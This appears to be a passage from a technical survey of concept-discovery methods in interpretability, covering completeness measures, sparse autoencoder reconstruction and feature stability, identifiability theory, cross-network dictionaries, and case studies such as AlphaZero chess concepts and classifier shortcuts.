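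*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of this argument. If a layer's activations lie in an *m*-dimensional subspace, *m* random directions are enough to recover them, even if the layer has far more channels. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that, for linear classifiers, the expected squared error from using random concepts falls linearly as their number grows and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as channels.

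Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested random directions in concept bottleneck models, in which a new classifier is trained on the concept scores of an existing network. The random directions reached competitive accuracy.

The same control would work for completeness. One would draw as many random directions as there are discovered concepts, train a new *g* for them in the same way, and compare the two scores on new images. Yeh and colleagues didn't report this comparison, but they did test their method without the completeness objective. Completeness was much lower, so *g* can't recover the labels from just any set of vectors. Those vectors still had to match particular patches closely, though, and random directions might preserve more information.

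It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.97 for film reviews comes from the concepts and how much from *g*. *CEBaB* (2022) used the same kind of map on restaurant reviews, with four concepts chosen by people: food, service, ambiance and noise. Completeness was above 0.9 for every model tested. These concepts may be sufficient, but a random control would make the result more convincing.

A concept can also contain useful information that the network ignores. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that the recovered accuracy depends only on how well the concept and the prediction predict each other when both are yes-or-no. Suppose half the photographs show police vans and the network always recognises them. If asphalt appears in 90% of the van photographs and 10% of the others, guessing "van" whenever there is asphalt is right 90% of the time. Asphalt then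 has a completeness of (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8 even if the network doesn't use it, which a deletion test could reveal.

### Testing the rebuilt activations

ICE's fidelity test passes rebuilt activations through the rest of the network, without a flexible map. Zhang and colleagues measure how often the predicted class stays the same and how much the class scores change. For example, if scores of 10 and 5 become 9 and 6, the relative error is (1 + 1) / (10 + 5) = 0.13.

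The two arbitrary directions do badly on this test. Their best approximation of fur is (1, 1, 0), and their best approximation of grass is (0.67, 2.33, 1.67). With the "dog" weights from before, (1, 0, 0.5), the score for fur falls from 2.5 to 1 and the score for grass rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so grass now scores higher for "dog" than fur does.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on two ResNet50 networks, one for ImageNet and one for birds, using 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA ranked first, NMF second and clustering third, and NMF fell further behind PCA as the number of concepts grew.

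They also suggested classifying with the rebuilt activations, so that the explanation would describe the classifier exactly. With 30 or more concepts, this lowered accuracy by only 2–5% for NMF and PCA, but the test considered just the top five classes as candidates. Each class also had its own dictionary, so 30 concepts per class means 30,000 for all of ImageNet.

### Concepts with several dimensions

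*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) introduced the subspace concepts that HU-MCD later adapted. MCD groups activations so that each can be written as a combination of a few others in its group. PCA then finds the main directions within each group, which span that concept's subspace. The remainder is everything perpendicular to all the concept subspaces.

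MCD calculates completeness from the network's weights, without training a map or measuring accuracy:

completeness = 1 − |*w*_rest|² / |*w*|²

Here *w* contains the class's weights and *w*_rest is the part of *w* in the remainder. The "dog" weights, (1, 0, 0.5), have a squared length of 1.25. If the concepts cover the first two channels, *w*_rest is (0, 0, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.25, so completeness is 0.8.

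A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the concepts recover 80% of the predictions. If the third channel had the same value in every image, leaving it out would barely change the predictions, but the score would still be 0.8.

Vielhaben and colleagues counted how many concepts each method needed to reach a completeness of 0.5 on ten ImageNet classes. They used ResNet50v2, a ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure, and also judged how the concepts looked:

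| Method | Concepts per class | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions (approximate) | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | Moderately broad |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 | Very broad, hard to tell apart |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 | One broad concept, the rest narrow |

A random subspace with 212 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions would have an average completeness of only about 0.1, so the result isn't due to chance. MCD needs about a thirtieth as many concepts as PCA, but more dimensions in total. Some of the complexity is therefore within the individual concepts, where a person looking at a few example images may not notice it.

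### What sparse autoencoders leave out

For language models, researchers replace a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word. They usually report the increase in cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If *p* falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the loss for that word rises from 0.69 to 0.80.

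This increase depends on the kind of error as well as its size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an earlier finding that SAE errors harmed predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found that this gap disappeared when the random changes were made along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors may therefore be no more harmful than other realistic changes to an activation.

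Engels and colleagues examined the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of language models from 2024. A linear function of the original activation predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and 70–95% of the variance in its squared size, so the errors weren't pure noise. Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same words as smaller ones.

The part of the error that a linear function can predict shrinks as the dictionary grows, so it seems to include concepts the SAE hasn't learned yet. In the middle layers, the remaining, nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, among SAEs with similar numbers of active features. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will never account for the whole activation. Both kinds of error increased the loss in proportion to their size. SAEs trained on the nonlinear part produced features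 that were harder to interpret.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the dictionary is right. Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 3,200 known vectors in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some vectors were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the true vectors and the other three designs found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

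When all the vectors were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. A related design, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 vectors. This test may be harder than the real problem, because random vectors overlap more in 100 dimensions than in the thousands of dimensions of a language model's layer. It still shows that one can't infer a dictionary's quality from explained variance.

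A random dictionary is a useful control here too. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied SAEs to models that represent places on Earth as vectors. In one model, with 16 active features, a random dictionary left 22% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for a trained one. Training clearly helped, but the random dictionary still explained 78% of the variance without any learned concept vectors.

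### Few concepts or high completeness?

Adding concepts generally makes an explanation more complete but gives people more to read. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) measured the accuracy of classifiers that use only discovered concepts. Averaged over three image collections, accuracy was already reasonable with 50 concepts, though even 50 is a lot for a person to keep in mind, and it nearly stopped improving at 300.

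The number of concepts needed also depends on how the network was trained. With five concepts for the "beach wagon" class, Vielhaben and colleagues measured a completeness of 0.89 for the original ResNet50 but only 0.49 for ResNet50v2. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less of ResNet50v2 than three covered of the original. ResNet50v2 was also more accurate on these classes, at 84% compared with 80%. A fixed number of concepts won't suit every network, but a single pair of networks can't show whether more accurate ones are generally harder to summarise.

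SAEs partly avoid the conflict because only a few features are active at a time. In the study of Earth embeddings, increasing the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 features changed the explained variance by less than 0.01 when 16 were active. Changing the number of active features had a much larger effect. A person would need to understand only those 16 features to explain one activation, but would need to understand the whole dictionary to know everything the layer represents.

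Yeh and colleagues make the coherence terms as strong as they can while keeping completeness high, usually above 0.95. They add that if a complete set of concepts makes no sense to people, the network may be using patterns that are hard to explain. But random directions could also be complete and make no sense, so that conclusion requires running the random control first.

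## Do repeated runs and different networks give the same concepts?

Two dictionaries can be equally complete and still contain different concepts. Suppose a layer has two channels and produces the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). The concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild both exactly, with coefficients 2 and 1 for the first activation and 1 and 2 for the second. The activations themselves would also work as concept vectors, with one concept for each activation. So would many other pairs, such as (3, 1) and (1, 3).

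NMF could return any of these answers because none of them needs a negative number. Adding the pure examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the data leaves only one two-concept solution, (1, 0) and (0, 1), apart from their order and lengths. The concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2) no longer work because rebuilding (1, 0) from them takes coefficients of 2/3 and −1/3, and NMF doesn't allow negative coefficients.

Concepts are identifiable if there is a mathematical guarantee that only one set of them fits the data, up to order and scale. Without this guarantee, two runs can return different concepts even if both fit the data perfectly.

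### What makes concepts identifiable?

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) shows that independent component analysis (ICA) can identify concepts if they occur independently of each other. ICA looks for directions with statistically independent coefficients.

If two concepts have perpendicular vectors and their strengths are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the activations fill a square. Values measured along the square's diagonals are not independent, because an activation at one corner is at the extreme of one diagonal and at zero on the other. Only the original directions give independent values. If the strengths instead followed Gaussian distributions with equal spread, the activations would form a round cloud, and any two perpendicular directions would give independent values. ICA can therefore recover the concepts only if at most one of them has Gaussian strengths.

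Real concepts are often correlated, as grass and dogs are in photographs. The same paper proposes two criteria that don't require concepts to be independent. One roughly requires each concept to affect a different part of the input, and the other is less strict. The paper proves that both recover correlated concepts, up to order and scale.

ICA usually assumes no more concepts than dimensions, which rules out superposition. Sparse dictionary learning allows more concepts but assumes that at most *s* of them are active at once. The concepts are identifiable if every group of 2*s* concept vectors is linearly independent, meaning that no vector in the group is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, two different weighted sums of at most *s* concept vectors could give the same activation.

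The three vectors at 120 degrees show how this can fail. They add up to zero, so coefficients of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) both give the activation (1.5, 0.87). The concepts are identifiable if only one is active at a time, but this condition can't guarantee it for two. (An SAE would reject the list with a negative coefficient, so the condition can be stricter than an SAE needs.)

### A general theorem and its assumptions

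Squires and Ravikumar proved a theorem that covers both ICA and sparse dictionary learning. If two sets of concepts explain the same activations, some function converts the strengths in one set into the strengths in the other. This function must be compatible with the assumptions about which strengths occur and about how concepts produce activations. If only reordering and rescaling are compatible with both, the concepts are identifiable.

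ICA assumes that activations are weighted sums of concepts. Under this assumption alone, any invertible linear mixing of the strengths fits the activations equally well. Requiring the strengths to be independent with a variance of 1 leaves only rotations and reflections. Ruling out Gaussian strengths as well leaves only changes of order and sign.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The researcher knows the exact distribution of the activations, as if from unlimited data.
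- Every combination of strengths that the model allows can occur.
- Different combinations always give different activations, apart from noise of a suitable form, such as Gaussian noise.

For NMF, the assumption about combinations would include nearly pure examples of each concept, which the two original activations lacked.

The theorem also covers some mixture models, which are related to k-means. Ordinary SAEs don't have the guarantee, because nothing in their design ensures that the concept vectors are sufficiently independent, though Squires and Ravikumar note that one can check a trained dictionary for this. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports a proof that a TopK SAE's features are unique if the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly, but SAEs for real networks have reconstruction errors.

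Real networks are unlikely to meet these assumptions exactly. Some combinations of concepts never occur, such as a dog that is not an animal. Noise makes the requirements harder to meet, because vectors that are technically independent may still be too similar to tell apart. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that avoid this problem.

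One common condition limits the overlap between concept vectors. In the version given in *Enforcing Orderedness*, the largest cosine between any two vectors, multiplied by one less than the number of active concepts, must be below 1. With 64 active concepts, no cosine could exceed about 0.016. But any 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.035, ignoring its sign, so a dictionary of that size can't meet the condition. Its concepts could still be unambiguous, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

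### How many features recur with another random seed?

Fel and colleagues measured the stability of PCA, k-means and NMF by changing the data. Most SAE studies keep the data fixed and change the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They compared two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

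By this definition, two runs shared only 42% of their features. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the others. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%.

A simpler way to match features is to pair each one with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several features share the same neighbour. Suppose features A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1, but only 0.2 and 0.3 with B2. The nearest-neighbour rule matches both to B1, while one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and leaves A2 with B2, a poor match at 0.3. In practice, Paulo and Belrose found little difference between the two rules.

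The threshold matters more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three different measures of agreement, which this invented example illustrates:

| Feature | Decoder cosine with its match | Encoder cosine with its match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The average decoder cosine is 0.70. Two of the three features pass a threshold of 0.7 on the decoder alone, and one passes if the encoder must meet the threshold too. Raising the decoder-only threshold to 0.8 also leaves one.

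Paulo and Belrose's similarities formed two groups, one high and one low, so a threshold between them is reasonable. An earlier report from EleutherAI, their research group, said that 0.7 excluded over 99% of the features for which the encoder and decoder gave different partners. But the average similarity was only 0.72 even when the partners agreed, so a much stricter threshold would probably reject many of these pairs. The earlier report also gave a shared fraction of 53% for the same layer and definition, so the exact figure of 42% deserves little weight.

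Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap among 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, with a feature reappearing in about 75% of the other runs on average. They used the same threshold of 0.7 but compared only decoder vectors and used half as many features. Paulo and Belrose had found that SAEs overlap more when they have smaller dictionaries, fewer active features or longer training.

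The share of features that recur across runs can depend heavily on how many are active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Following the advice to allow more active features when concepts split may therefore make the dictionary less repeatable.

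The same study predicted which features would be stable from six statistics of a single run. The prediction ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only how often each feature was active. This could help researchers who can't train several SAEs.

Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs overlap more than TopK ones, but another group found the opposite. One possible reason is that the studies differed in how they treated features that are never active.

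### Concept vectors tied to real data

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) restricts the concept vectors in order to make dictionaries more stable. As in convex NMF, each vector must be a weighted average of data points, usually the centres found by k-means. A relaxed version allows a small deviation from this average.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue that the reported stability came from how the runs were initialised. Both runs used the same k-means centres as their starting dictionaries, so the distance between the dictionaries was zero before training. Their agreement after training could simply mean that neither dictionary had changed much.

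They tested this by starting an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres. The table shows the average of 1 minus the cosine between matched vectors, so a lower distance means better agreement:

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
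| Ordinary, k-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAE with the k-means start was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. When Brzozowski and Chung gave both types random starts on Pythia, the distance between archetypal dictionaries fell from 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while the distance between ordinary ones reached 0.17. The archetypal restriction therefore seems to slow agreement between dictionaries, at least in this setting.

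They also found that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement when activations are far from zero. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. The researchers centred the activations in this way before computing the distances in the table.

The k-means control is convincing, although the experiments covered photographs of rabbits and one layer of a small language model, and the researchers did not search for the best settings. A shared starting point helps reproduce an analysis, as does reusing the same random seed, but neither shows that the data determines the concepts.

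In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung instead tie each feature's encoder weights to its concept vector. This improved agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, and they also report better reconstruction.

### Sparse coding instead of an encoder

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that the encoder was part of the problem. Mistakes in its coefficients affect how training changes the dictionary. Their method, ConSDL, removes the encoder and repeats these steps:

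1. For each activation, find the non-negative coefficients that minimise half the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients.
2. Keep the concepts that have non-zero coefficients, but recompute their strengths without the penalty.
3. Hold the coefficients fixed and update the concept vectors, with a penalty for similar vectors that are active together.

In the example with three vectors at 120 degrees, the encoder gave 1.5 and 0 for concepts present at strengths 2 and 1. With λ = 0.1, step 1 gives 1.8 and 0.8, and step 2 corrects these to 2 and 1.

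The researchers compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. ConSDL's matched concept vectors from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.84, which was 17.6% above the SAE average but only 1.9% above the best SAE. Their coefficients had an average correlation of 0.78, which was 35.9% above the SAE average and 13.3% above the best SAE on that measure.

ConSDL's reconstructions were about as good as the SAEs', so its main drawback is the extra computation. No one has yet shown that it works on models with billions of parameters.

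Duplicate concepts can inflate such scores. Removing the penalty in step 3 raised the average cosine for CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85 in the same setting, but the dictionary then contained 5,564 duplicates, compared with one under the full method. Studies of stability should therefore also report how many distinct concepts a dictionary contains.

Choi and colleagues also tested 16 kinds of synthetic data with known concepts, and ConSDL recovered the concepts almost perfectly in all of them. Across the methods and settings, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds also tended to be closer to the true concepts, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports treating low agreement as a warning sign when the true concepts are unknown. But the synthetic activations were built as sparse sums of concept vectors, and real activations may not have that structure.

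### Comparing different networks

Comparing concepts from two networks is harder because their activation spaces have unrelated coordinates. One network could represent fur as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1). The cosine between these vectors is zero, although both networks have the concept. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes nine versions of a small Pythia model trained with different seeds. An SAE for one version worked very badly on the others, but the post argues that the versions have the same features up to an unknown rotation.

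*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains on several networks at once, so it doesn't need to compare their directions. At each step, it encodes one network's activations for an image, then uses the resulting coefficients to rebuild every network's activations for that image. Each network has its own concept vectors, but a given coefficient stands for the same concept in every network.

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) instead uses one dictionary shared by all the networks and a private dictionary for each. A learned gate divides every coefficient between the shared and private dictionaries. Zhu and Luo trained this system on three image networks: DINOv2, SigLIP (an image-and-text network like CLIP) and a vision transformer (ViT). Together, the shared and private dictionaries explained 60% of the variance.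 The shared dictionary alone explained 54%, and the private ones explained 11%.

These figures suggest that the networks have a lot in common, but the training encourages this result. It rewards the shared dictionary for reconstructing activations without the private dictionaries, and it rewards different networks for using the same shared coefficients. No term rewards the private dictionaries for reconstructing activations without the shared one.

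A shared dictionary doesn't guarantee shared concepts either. It could contain both (1, 0) and (0, 1) as vectors for fur, with each network using a different one. The reward for matching coefficients discourages this. Zhu and Luo report that the reconstructions also made it much easier to match the same input across networks. They reused the dictionary on CLIP, which was not part of the training, and the error was about 50% lower than when predicting the average. A random dictionary would be an important comparison here too.

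### Can joint training impose agreement?

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of agreement. Translation means that one can encode an activation from one network and decode it into the other network's activation for the same input. Concept consistency means that both networks use the same coefficients.

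Translation can succeed without consistency. Suppose the second network's dictionary has one vector for fur, one for grass, and a third, equal to their sum, for fur and grass together. For the same photograph, the first network's encoder gives (1, 1, 0) and the second's gives (0, 0, 1). The second network's decoder turns both lists into the same activation, so translation works perfectly even though the encoders share no active concepts.

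Dhimoila and colleagues proved that the two properties are equivalent under ideal conditions, but found that neither reliably produced the other in real SAEs. Their method, CoSAE, combines both goals and matched or beat Universal SAEs on the measure that Universal SAEs target. Only 1% of its data had to consist of pairs in which both networks received the same input. Methods without such pairs failed to match real activations correctly.

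They also asked people to find a concept's counterpart in another network. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated the concept and chose between two sets of images from the other network. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for well-aligned concepts as for concepts from SAEs trained without alignment. This suggests their benchmark measures something people can see.

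Dhimoila and colleagues' results also show how training can create apparent agreement. Crosscoders, another joint method, add the outputs of every network's encoder to get one list of coefficients, so the networks agree by design. When the researchers used the encoders separately, the encoders generally could not translate between networks, and their coefficients did not match.

Translation works on new images only if one network's activations contain information about the other's, so at least some of what joint training finds is already in the networks. But joint training can determine how that information is divided into concepts. If two networks both produced the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), joint training could give both networks the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), while separate training might give each network different vectors and fit the activations equally well. A better test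 of shared concepts is to find them separately in each network and compare their coefficients on new images.

### Are unstable features artefacts?

Features that appear in only one run have two main explanations. They may be artefacts of training, or the network may have more real concepts than one dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different selection.

Paulo and Belrose found some evidence for the larger set. In one SAE, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 when a language model used it to detect the feature. The feature it was paired with in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. The second run may have missed a real pattern, but the high score doesn't rule out an artefact, because Heap and colleagues also got high description scores from randomised networks.

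The repeated runs rule out the simplest version of this explanation. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other runs (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), but Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% were. So some features must be much easier to find than others, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

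Gerasimov and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that different runs divide the same region of activation space differently. Suppose a network arranges the days of the week in a circle. One SAE might describe the circle with vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with vectors at 60, 180 and 300. No vector has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any vector in the other SAE, so all six would count as unstable. Yet both SAEs describe the same plane, and neither set of directions is more correct than the other.

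In their SAEs, the unstable vectors lay in similar regions across seeds. This evidence is less specific than the circle, because the vectors spread over about 60% of the layer's effective dimensions. A random subspace that large would contain, on average, about 60% of an arbitrary vector's squared length.

Removing unstable features changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned parts of words, capital letters or punctuation, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings.

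With the largest dictionary for CLIP, ConSDL found about 9,000 features that recurred across seeds, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. For example, the ReLU SAE had one broad feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had separate ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Ordinary SAEs therefore seem to miss some repeatable patterns, although repeatability alone doesn't show that the network uses them.

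The most plausible account combines all three explanations. Some features recur because the data strongly favours them, some real patterns are easy to miss, and some features depend on an arbitrary choice of directions. Anyone making a claim about a particular feature should check whether it reappears with other seeds and starting dictionaries and, if it does, test whether the network uses it.

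## What have people learned from discovered concepts?

The best evidence for a discovery method is a finding that surprised the people who used it and then held up in a separate experiment. The husky and wolf benchmark doesn't provide such evidence, because its designers already knew about the bias that participants had to find. The evidence is also weaker if a simpler method would have found the same thing.

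### A photographer's tag and a blue border

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) compared two image classifiers that both recognised horses accurately. One was a neural network, and the other was an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise measurements from small patches of an image. LRP heatmaps showed that the network relied on the horse and its rider, while the older model relied mostly on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag in that corner naming their source, and nobody had noticed these tags.

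The researchers confirmed this by editing photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs made the older model much less confident but hardly affected the network. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

They had found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. To examine whole datasets, they developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and clusters them by linking each one to similar ones and looking for groups with few links between them. The number of eigenvalues near zero suggests how many groups there are. If the groups had no links between them, there would be one eigenvalue of exactly zero for each group. A few links raise some of these values slightly, so 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4 would suggest four groups.

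For the older model's horse photographs, SpRAy found four groups:

- a horse and rider
- a tag in an upright photograph
- a tag in a wide photograph
- hurdles and other surroundings

This added little to what the researchers already knew about the tag, but SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

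SpRAy compares where the relevance falls in each image without considering what is there. This is probably why it put the same tag into two groups, and it could easily miss a shortcut that appears in a different place in each photograph. PCX avoids this problem by clustering predictions according to the units they rely on.

Finding a shortcut is also easier than removing it, as Dreyer and colleagues found with the melanoma network.

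### What factorization found in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that DeepMind trained only by having it play against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search through possible continuations. Because its training included no human games, it could have learned concepts that people don't have.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) mostly tested for known concepts. They took measures such as king safety from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, added 116 of their own, and trained linear models to predict each one from the network's activations. Many became predictable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network's relative piece values also approached those in chess books.

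The linear models usually stopped improving about halfway through the network. The later layers were therefore either choosing a move or computing something that wasn't on the researchers' list of concepts. Discovery would be most useful in these layers, but when McGrath and colleagues applied NMF to the activations, they could easily interpret some factors and couldn't explain most of the later ones. Nearly everything the researchers learned about AlphaZero came from the labelled concepts and from AlphaZero's moves.

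### Finding concepts to teach

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used the program's search to look for concepts behind its plans. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for a concept vector *v* with

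*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

at every step *t*, where *z*⁺ₜ is the activation in the chosen line and *z*⁻ₜ is the activation in a worse one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Among the vectors that satisfy the conditions, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size. (The inequality needs a positive margin, since otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it.)

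Suppose the chosen line gives the activations (2, 1) and (3, 1), and a worse line gives (1, 1) and (1, 2). The differences are (1, 0) and (2, −1). With a margin of 1, the answer is *v* = (1, 0), so the plan amounts to increasing the first channel. This needs no human labels, because AlphaZero's own choices show which lines are better.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues checked the method on labelled chess concepts in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). At the layer they used for most of their analysis, the inequalities held for 76% to 100% of new examples, depending on the set of concepts. A random direction would satisfy about half of such inequalities.

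Many of the vectors applied to only one position or represented familiar ideas, so the researchers filtered them in two steps:

1. Teachability. They collected other positions that fitted the vector and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the final version's move in them. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the vectors.
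2. Novelty. They checked whether they could rebuild the vector more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors.

Out of 1,000 vectors, only about 17 would pass both filters. In the examples the researchers show, training the earlier version of AlphaZero on a concept's positions helped it much more than training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The novelty filter is less convincing because a plan that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could also count as new.

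### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
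| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move before retreating the bishop to a good square, although the natural move is to bring it there directly. The pawn move weakens the position around the opponent's king, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called another of its ideas useful but "not natural".

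Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, and the numbers are small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

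The study also describes no control group, so it can't show that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. They may have learned to look for stranger moves in general, as the researchers acknowledge, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Giving other grandmasters random puzzles from AlphaZero's games would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers used this control with the earlier versions of AlphaZero but not with people. Players already learn by studying chess programs' games, so it's unclear how much the concept vectors added.

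### Hypotheses about text and proteins

In the headline example from Peng and colleagues, the autoencoder features that predict clicks are hypotheses that researchers still need to test on headlines not used in the search. This is essential with a large dictionary, because if 1,000 features have nothing to do with clicks, about 50 of them will still pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Retesting those 50 on new headlines would leave two or three.

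Even a feature that passes again might not cause the clicks. Surprising headlines may belong to more interesting articles, so a better experiment would show readers different headlines for the same article. Researchers could also give a language model some popular and unpopular headlines and ask how they differ. If its suggestions predicted clicks as well as the features do, there would be little reason to train an autoencoder.

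Peng and colleagues also cite research that applies sparse autoencoders to protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences. Biologists have already catalogued many parts of proteins, so researchers can check whether a feature matches one of them. A match is good evidence that the method finds real patterns, but biologists learn nothing new from it. A feature that matches nothing could reflect a discovery, a gap in the catalogue or an artefact of training, and researchers would probably need a laboratory experiment to find out which.

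### What distinguishes Chopin from Bach?

In *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier*, Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues (2022) studied a network that identifies which of 13 composers wrote a 20-second piano excerpt. It was right 93% of the time.

The researchers factorized the network's activations for two composers at a time, using NMF and a related method that also compresses the time and pitch dimensions. Three to five concepts were enough to preserve the network's choice between the two composers. This is a fairly easy test, since a single good concept might separate two very different composers.

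The explanation for each concept plays the five excerpts in which the concept is strongest and marks where it occurs. One concept that favoured Chopin over Bach consisted mainly of fast runs in thirds, sixths or octaves, high on the keyboard. The researchers chose this description themselves and left a formal evaluation by musicologists for later. They also found concepts that were hard to name, and one that seemed to include some unrelated low notes.

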